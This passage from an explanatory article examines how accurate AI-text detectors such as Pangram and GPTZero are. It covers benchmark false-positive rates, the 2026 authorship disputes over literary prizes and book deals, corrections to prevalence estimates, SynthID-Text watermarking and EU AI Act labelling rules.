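| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Only Pangram met the 0.5% cap while catching nearly all the texts from every generator. OriginalityAI missed only 0.8% of Gemini's texts but 23% of Claude Opus 4's.

GPTZero missed 100% of the machine texts under the 0.5% cap on false positives because of just a few human passages. Its scores are nearly all-or-nothing, and 14 human passages stayed above the threshold wherever Jabarian and Imas set it between 0.1 and 0.9. The cap allows about ten, so GPTZero could meet it only by flagging nothing. With a cap of 1%, the 14 errors were acceptable and GPTZero was a good detector again.

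It may be unwise to allow as many false positives as the cap permits. To reach the miss rates in the table, Pangram had to flag about ten human passages. With its threshold at 0.5, it flagged no human passages and still caught over 97% of the machine texts. A school worried about false accusations would probably prefer that setting.

The corpus is also too small to test very strict caps. Jabarian and Imas tried a cap of 0.01%, but a single false positive among 1,992 passages is already a rate of 0.05%. They set the thresholds on the same human passages they used for the comparison, as RAID did, so a detector could exceed its cap on new texts.

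The audit's finding that Pangram was the cheapest detector is now out of date. In 2025, Pangram charged about 5 cents to check an average novel excerpt, while GPTZero charged 13. The Decoder reports that Pangram 4 costs 5 cents per 100 words. At that rate, checking the same excerpt costs about 48 cents.

### Human texts that may have been in the training data

The audit's human passages came from public collections, including Amazon and Yelp reviews and novels from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Emi and Spero used the same three sources for their own benchmark, and reviews and books make up most of their training pool. Pangram may therefore have trained on some of the passages it later classified correctly. Hard negative mining makes this more concerning because it finds human texts that the classifier mislabels and trains the classifier to label them correctly.

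A detector that had memorised old texts could label those human and everything else machine-generated. It would do very well in the audit but wrongly flag almost all new human writing. In July, VeryFinePrint (2026), a blogger who runs an online community for readers of romance novels, tested this possibility in *Scanning for Pangram errors*. They bought 45 old books for which they found no digital edition on Amazon or the Internet Archive, scanned the pages and ran all 2.9 million words through Pangram.

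Pangram divided the books into 8,029 segments and labelled one as AI and three as AI-assisted. All four contained text that no human author had written. An AI model had converted the scans into text and generated tables for blank pages, including one in Chinese in the novel *Double Duty Nurse*.

This is good evidence against simple memorisation, since a detector that relied on it would have flagged most of the books. It is less useful for measuring a very low error rate. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives the company's overall false positive rate as about one in 10,000. If that figure is right, a test of this size would produce no false positives about 45% of the time. (VeryFinePrint treats the figure as the chance that a flagged text is human, which also depends on how common machine-generated text is among the texts tested.) Old novels may also be easier than modern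 essays to tell from chatbot prose.

Recent writing would be a better test, but it is hard to find recent texts that people certainly wrote without AI help. Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 news articles published after the release of every language model in their study. They used Pangram's labels to decide which articles people had written, so this part of the study could not reveal Pangram's mistakes.

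Another of their datasets contains stories that people wrote in their own words from a language model's ideas. Pangram 4.1 labelled 4% of a sample of these stories as machine prose, apparently two out of 50, while Claude Fable 5.2 classified them all correctly. Pangram's perfect record on 9,687 human documents in the same study excludes these stories because it covers only texts whose ideas also came from people. Two errors are too few for a reliable rate, and the writers may have borrowed some of the model's phrasing. Still, the result suggests that Pangram may make more mistakes when people write from an AI outline, as many students now do.

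### A closed system with an open relative

Outsiders cannot inspect the commercial version of Pangram or its full training data, and the company can change the detector at any time. However, Pangram published the EditLens dataset and source code in 2026 so that anyone can train a similar detector. There is also a small open version based on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used the open version to study more than five million web pages. They also ran the commercial Pangram 4 on some of the data and found that the two detectors' errors were too closely related for their results to count as independent evidence. Studying the open version can therefore reveal something about the commercial one. The open version wrongly flagged more pages than Binoculars on .com sites but fewer on .gov and .edu sites.

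### Isolated failures

Critics sometimes share a single human text that Pangram has flagged, but some false flags are expected even if the company's figures are correct. The Decoder reports that Pangram had 120,000 monthly users in June 2026. If each checked ten human texts a month, a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 120 false flags a month. One example therefore cannot refute the claimed rate, though a false flag matters a great deal to the person who wrote the text.

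A group of similar failures would be more revealing, because the error rate varies with the kind of writing. In the company's tests, Masrour and colleagues found that version 3.3 wrongly flagged 0.49% of poems, compared with 0.02% of academic texts in English. They also warn of more false positives on bullet-point lists, instructions, templates, reference sections and dense equations. The error rate for a lab report or a form letter is therefore likely to be higher than the overall rate.

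### Independent tests in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI available in June 2026. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from short, plain prompts and another 297 imitating those writers. For each imitation, the model received five of the writer's passages as examples.

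| Detector | Human texts flagged | Plain machine texts missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| OriginalityAI | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

GPTZero did almost as well as Pangram here, so the large gap between them at the audit's strictest caps may be a poor guide to their performance on ordinary prose a year later. Pangram's result on human texts has the same limitation as the audit's, because many of the passages were public and by well-known writers. With 495 passages, the actual false positive rate could also be as high as 0.6%.

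The imitations were harder for all three detectors to catch. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific passages but only one of the 99 fiction passages from the three models combined. Scientific writing follows strict conventions, which may leave less room for a model's own habits to appear. Epoch AI counted Pangram's "mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting them as detections lowers its share of missed imitations from 10% to 6%.

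Detectors also agree less often on real articles than these controlled tests suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that an older version of Pangram had flagged and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero disagreed with Pangram on only ten of the articles labelled human, but it classified 108 of the 500 flagged articles as human. Nobody knows for certain who wrote those 108 articles, so the comparison cannot show which detector was right.

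## Detector results as evidence in publishing, journalism and research

Nobody knows for certain who wrote the 118 newspaper articles on which Pangram and GPTZero disagreed. Publishers and prize organisers usually face the same uncertainty when a detector flags a text, and in 2026 several had to decide publicly anyway. They looked at drafts, notes and timestamps, and reached opposite decisions on similar evidence.

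### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In May 2026 the literary magazine Granta published the prize's five regional winners, including "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. Scroll.in reports that the researcher Nabeel S Qureshi pointed to passages he considered typical of ChatGPT. A scientist at Pangram then said that three of the five stories seemed to be partly or wholly AI-written, but no winning story from before 2025 did.

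Granta also asked Claude about Nazir's story. Claude's output, quoted in Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), was that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". This is hard to weigh without knowing how often Claude gives the same answer about stories written by humans. GPT-4, for example, had flagged over 95% of TuringBench's human articles as machine-generated.

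Nazir denied using AI. He said he had written six or seven drafts with speech-to-text software on his phone and refined each sentence, according to ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta's partnership with Commonwealth short story*. Granta said in a statement that the authors under suspicion strongly rejected the accusations.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, spent a month on a review. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, its director-general, Razmi Farook (2026), called detectors "useful indicators" that cannot settle a case alone. The foundation did not run one, citing concerns about ownership and consent for unpublished work, but that reason is weak for these five stories because Granta had already published them. Reviewers interviewed the winners, examined their working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and concluded that none had used AI. Farook's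 statement does not describe the drafts' contents, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

Nazir later won the overall prize from 7,806 entries, as Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports. Granta stopped publishing the winners, citing its "editorial integrity". The foundation has since put off opening the 2027 prize until January to review its entry rules, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Commonwealth Foundation delays entry for 2027 Short Story Prize*.

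The foundation's finding is hard to reconcile with Pangram's published error rate. If the detector wrongly flags one human text in 10,000 and its errors are independent, the chance of three false flags among five stories is about one in 100 billion. So either someone used AI in some way, or Pangram makes far more mistakes on recent prize fiction than on texts in general. Its errors could also cluster, because one jury chose all five stories and may have favoured a certain style. The lack of flags on earlier winners is evidence against a high error rate for such fiction, but weaker evidence if Pangram trained on those stories.

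### The Caine Prize

The Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing on 6 October 2026 with "The Blue Fighter". Five days later, The Atlantic published an article by Vauhini Vara that questioned who had written the story, according to CNN's *'An impossible argument to win'* (2026). Pangram had flagged all of it except an excerpt from another author's poem.

Kundizeza wrote on X that the story was entirely his own and reflected his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic turmoil (Mutsaka, 2026, *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*). He also objected to an argument based on the story's differences from his earlier work, saying that a writer can change style or improve over five or more years.

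The Caine Prize organisers interviewed the Zimbabwean winner accused of using AI and analysed the metadata of his drafts. *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (NPR, 2026) reports that the review took a month and established that he had worked on the story for 27 hours. He kept the award. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) adds that publishers who submit stories and all shortlisted writers will now have to make a declaration about AI, and that the prize will issue a policy on its use.

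The Atlantic defended its article by pointing out that Pangram had rated the previous 25 winners 100% human. This is useful evidence because it tests the detector on the same kind of writing. But 25 stories is a small sample, and even if Pangram wrongly flagged one such story in ten, it would have about a 7% chance of passing all 25. Pangram may also have trained on some of the older stories.

The 27 hours also have limits as evidence, because timestamps record when someone worked on a file, and a person can spend many hours revising sentences that a chatbot supplied. Drafts that show rough sentences gradually becoming finished ones are more persuasive, since they would take a lot of work to fake. Neither the time spent nor the family history proves who first worded a particular paragraph.

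### Withdrawn novels and a lost job

Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in Texas, sold his first crime novel and a second book to Minotaur, an imprint of Macmillan, in a deal worth over $2 million. KERA News' *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026) reports that an editor accused him of using AI for parts of the novel. His agents withdrew the manuscript. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) quotes an email in which they wrote that they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved".

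Falade denied the accusation. He said he had time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). The post also reports that the agency had asked him about AI before the sale and that parts of his account later changed. Ruberry's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026) credits the detector with helping to end a lucrative book deal, presumably this one. But the agents' stated reason was that they could not verify his account, which takes less evidence than showing that a machine wrote the book.

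A British agent made a similar decision about *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens. In a letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt reposted on Substack, the agent wrote that the author had shown her eleven drafts and a notebook of plans and character notes, but she still described "a significant question-mark over the novel". O'Connor Mertens had told the agent that she did not use AI, and her contract with the agency prohibited it. She denies the allegations in The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, citing her drafts, handwritten notes and research.

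Schmidt asks why Pangram flagged the novel if two other detectors did not. Such disagreement doesn't show which detector is wrong, because a less sensitive detector misses more machine text. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a test of four detectors on 160 academic papers, in which Pangram was the most consistently accurate. It recognised AI use in 37 of 40 papers that combined human and machine text, and in 37 of 40 papers in which a person had rewritten machine text.

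Drafts helped to clear Kundizeza and Nazir but did not save O'Connor Mertens's submission. One likely reason is that the organisations faced different risks. Prize organisers who withdraw an award make a public accusation. An agent who sells a book vouches for it to publishers and may be liable if the author's assurances are false.

Most writers who lose work because a detector flagged their text never get a review. NPR reported on Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with over 20 years' experience. Several detectors had flagged her sample for a book proposal, and she replied that she had written every word. The client confirmed the scan but told NPR that she had hired someone else for experience and fit. McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags, but she has no way to confirm it.

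### Estimates for whole collections

Researchers also run detectors on thousands of documents to measure how common machine writing has become. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, ran Pangram on economics papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication, and on working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Almost half of the arXiv papers and about a quarter of the NBER papers contained at least one 300-word window that Pangram classified as AI. Almost none did in 2022, and the sharpest growth began in 2025. Pangram supplied $5,000 worth of free scans for the project.

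A long paper can easily have at least one flagged window, since a paper of 12,000 words has 40 separate windows. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human windows, independently of one another, a third of entirely human papers would have at least one flag. At an error rate of one window in 10,000, only 0.4% would. The papers from 2022 help check the error rate, because a rate near 1% would have produced many flags then too. One window may be a small part of a paper, so the result also doesn't mean that machines wrote half the text of economics papers.

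The 2025 study of American newspapers applied Pangram to about 186,000 articles that some 1,500 papers published that summer. Pangram classified around 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. The share was higher at small local papers and for some subjects, such as weather. Opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* were about six times as likely to be flagged as news articles in the same papers. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles, and only five disclosed any use of AI.

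Peer reviewers use chatbots too. In November 2025, *Nature* reported Pangram's analysis of about 75,800 peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The company classified 21% as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half.

Goldsmith-Pinkham cites an estimate by Dolezal and colleagues that by the first half of 2025, up to 35% of all websites appearing in a given month were AI-generated or AI-assisted.

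### Correcting a total

Anyone who knows a detector's error rates can correct estimates like these. If q is the share of texts that the detector flags, and b, r and f are again the base rate, recall and false positive rate, then

q = b·r + (1 − b)·f

Solving for b gives

b = (q − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 210 of a conference's 1,000 peer reviews. The estimated share written by machines is (0.21 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 0.225, which is about 225 reviews. The detector caught about 202 of them and wrongly flagged about eight of the 775 written by humans. The conference can publish the corrected total, but it cannot correct individual verdicts this way because the calculation does not identify which eight reviews were wrongly flagged.

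An error in the assumed false positive rate also affects conclusions about individuals much more than the estimated total. The next table keeps the 210 flags and the 90% recall and changes only that rate.

| False positive rate | Estimated machine-written reviews | Reviewers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 232 | 1 |
| 1% | 225 | 8 |
| 5% | 188 | 41 |

The estimated total falls by less than a fifth from the first row to the last, while the number of people wrongly flagged rises from one to 41. An organiser could therefore be roughly right about the scale of the problem and still accuse dozens of honest reviewers.

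In the newspaper study, GPTZero passed 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had flagged and flagged 10 of 500 that Pangram had passed. If both samples are typical of the whole collection, GPTZero would have flagged about 8.9% of all the articles, almost the same as Pangram's 9%, even though it would have passed more than a fifth of the articles that Pangram flagged.

The false positive rate is usually estimated from older writing of the same kind, such as the economics papers from 2022. The estimate is unreliable if the detector trained on those papers or if people's writing has changed since. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) quotes the journalist Alex Kirshner, who worries about having "started to internalize" how a chatbot thinks. If many writers pick up a chatbot's habits, the false positive rate will rise and some of the apparent growth in machine writing will be an error. But the rate would have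 to rise enormously to explain a jump from almost none to almost half.

### Proof, grounds for inquiry or nothing

Few people in these disputes say outright that a flag is proof. The Atlantic has said that a flag from a very accurate detector makes it "in the public interest to raise the possibility" that the detector is right. But publishing that possibility has much the same effect on the accused author as a verdict. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still believe the Pangram result after the review, and that anyone who argues with a score is "seen as being, you know, anti-tech".

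The argument for treating a detector's flag as close to proof relies on Pangram's very low error rate in controlled tests. The argument is strong when the text resembles those in the tests, but weaker for new kinds of writing or heavily revised text. It doesn't apply to detectors with higher error rates.

Farook holds that a flag is an indicator and that other evidence must settle the matter. The Authors Guild, the largest American organisation for published writers, takes a position close to this and warns against accusing a writer on the basis of a detector alone. It has also said that using detectors creates an atmosphere "reminiscent of witch hunts", while acknowledging that undetected machine text can damage readers' trust in authors.

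An inquiry burdens authors by asking them to prove that they did not use a machine. Someone who writes by hand, or overwrites a single file, may have no drafts to show, and a dishonest author can ask a chatbot for several rough versions. Drafts are still better evidence than a second scan by the same detector, which will usually repeat any mistake in the first.

Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, comes closer to giving flags no weight. He calls detectors unreliable and biased against people who speak "non-standard" English, and objects that someone scanned years of winning stories without their authors' permission. As evidence of bias, he links to the Stanford result on the detectors of early 2023, which later tests of Pangram have not reproduced. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, makes a broader charge of racism in publishing. Her charge could hold even for a detector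 with equal error rates across groups, if people check Black authors more often.

Neil Clarke, the editor of the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, distinguishes between rejecting a submission and accusing its author. His magazine received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when he had to temporarily stop accepting them. He doesn't use detectors himself, but thinks they could help an overwhelmed editor who checks their findings. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," he told NPR. An editor can reject a story for any reason, and a mistaken rejection loses the author one sale. It seems reasonable to demand much more evidence for a public accusation, which can end a career if it is mistaken. But McGraw's experience suggests that quiet rejections can also do harm, because the writer never gets to answer.

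### How the author used AI, and whether it mattered

Even a correct flag doesn't show how the writer used a chatbot, because the detector analyzes only the finished wording. The writer may have asked for a whole story, or dictated a draft and had a chatbot tidy the sentences. A writer can also take a plot from a chatbot and write every sentence alone, and a detector of machine prose should pass that text.

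Evidence other than detector results may not settle how a writer used AI either. The Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary award, dropped a novel by the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien from its longlist after an investigation, NPR reports. Orélien denies using AI. *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over* (2026), a news post by Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software, reports that an outside analysis found AI-related markers in the metadata of some of his files. His publisher cut ties with him but said it could not establish exactly how he had used AI. Such markers could appear whether AI wrote a full draft or only checked the spelling.

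Whether using AI is a violation depends on the rules in force. O'Connor Mertens's agency contract banned AI, so any use in her manuscript would have breached it. The Caine Prize announced its declarations and policy only after the dispute. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, so a flagged review could still comply. The Week reports that publishers have added strict AI clauses to book deals, though many writers doubt that clauses that rely on honesty will prevent much AI use.

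A detector's flag is no evidence about whether the text is true. An economist may have a chatbot write up a correct regression, and a columnist can invent a quotation without any help. Language models sometimes make up sources, so machine-written passages may deserve closer checking, but that means looking up the sources. Readers skip this step when they dismiss a paper as false because it was flagged or trust it because it wasn't.

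### Labels and readers' trust

Some platforms now show detector results directly to readers. Substack, a newsletter company, agreed in 2026 to let readers scan posts with Pangram. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), Substack's co-founder Chris Best argues that readers lose trust in authors, including those who use AI thoughtfully, when they have to wonder whether writing is real. He gives this as a reason for the partnership but offers no evidence that scanning restores trust.

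Experiments suggest that labelling text as AI-generated lowers trust in it, even when the label is wrong. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by people. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect. Participants mostly assumed that "AI-generated" meant a machine had done all the work.

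In *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, Toff and Simon (2024) found something similar with whole articles. American readers trusted news less when a label attributed it to AI, although they did not judge the articles less accurate or fair. Listing an article's sources removed most of the loss of trust.

In both experiments the researchers chose the labels, so readers were not reacting to a detector's result or a public scandal. If a detector's flag affects readers the way a label does, an honest writer who is wrongly flagged loses about as much trust as a writer who is correctly flagged for using AI. A label that describes what the AI did might reduce trust less, but a detector can't supply that information.

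The evidence of how accusations affect writers is mainly personal accounts. Kirshner runs his work through Pangram before publication and rewrites his own sentences to pass its check. McGraw avoids the long dash she learned to use in journalism school, and sometimes leaves out commas in the hope that inconsistency will look human. These changes don't make their writing more honest and may make it worse.

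### Marks placed by the generator

A watermark is a different kind of evidence because the company that runs the generator deliberately adds it to the text. Google DeepMind described its system, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024 and has used it in the Gemini chatbot. Its watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that readers cannot see.

Before each token is chosen, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The scores look random to anyone without the key. In the simplest version, the system draws two candidates according to the model's usual probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie. The full system runs a knockout tournament of many such rounds, with a new set of scores for each.

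Someone with the key checks a text by adding up its scores. A person writing without the key will choose a word that scores 1 about half the time, so 200 tokens of human writing should total about 100, and chance would rarely move that total by more than 14. When the generator draws two different candidates, at least one of them scores 1 in three cases out of four, so a marked text of the same length should total about 150.

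The pattern is much weaker when the generator has little choice of words. If both draws produce the same word 80% of the time, as they might in a list of facts, the expected total for a marked text falls to 110, which a human text could easily reach. Longer texts and the extra rounds of the full system make the pattern easier to detect.

A watermark's main advantage over a detector is that its false positives depend on chance rather than style. A learner of English with a small vocabulary is about as likely to be wrongly flagged as a novelist, since neither can know which words the key favours. The company that holds the key can also calculate this risk in advance, without collecting human texts similar to the one being tested.

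Watermarking works only if the provider adds the mark, protects the key and gives others a way to check for it. One company's key can't be used to check text from another company's model. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out the watermarking step, and thorough rewording or translation weakens the pattern. A missing watermark is therefore very weak evidence of a human author. Finding a watermark also doesn't show whether the model wrote the piece or polished someone's draft.

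Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, as far as this is technically feasible. An amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The requirement doesn't cover tools that only help with standard editing or leave the user's text substantially unchanged.

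Under Article 50, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest has a separate duty to disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper could therefore print a watermarked article without a label if an editor had reviewed it and the paper took responsibility for it. The duty would not normally apply to a short story.
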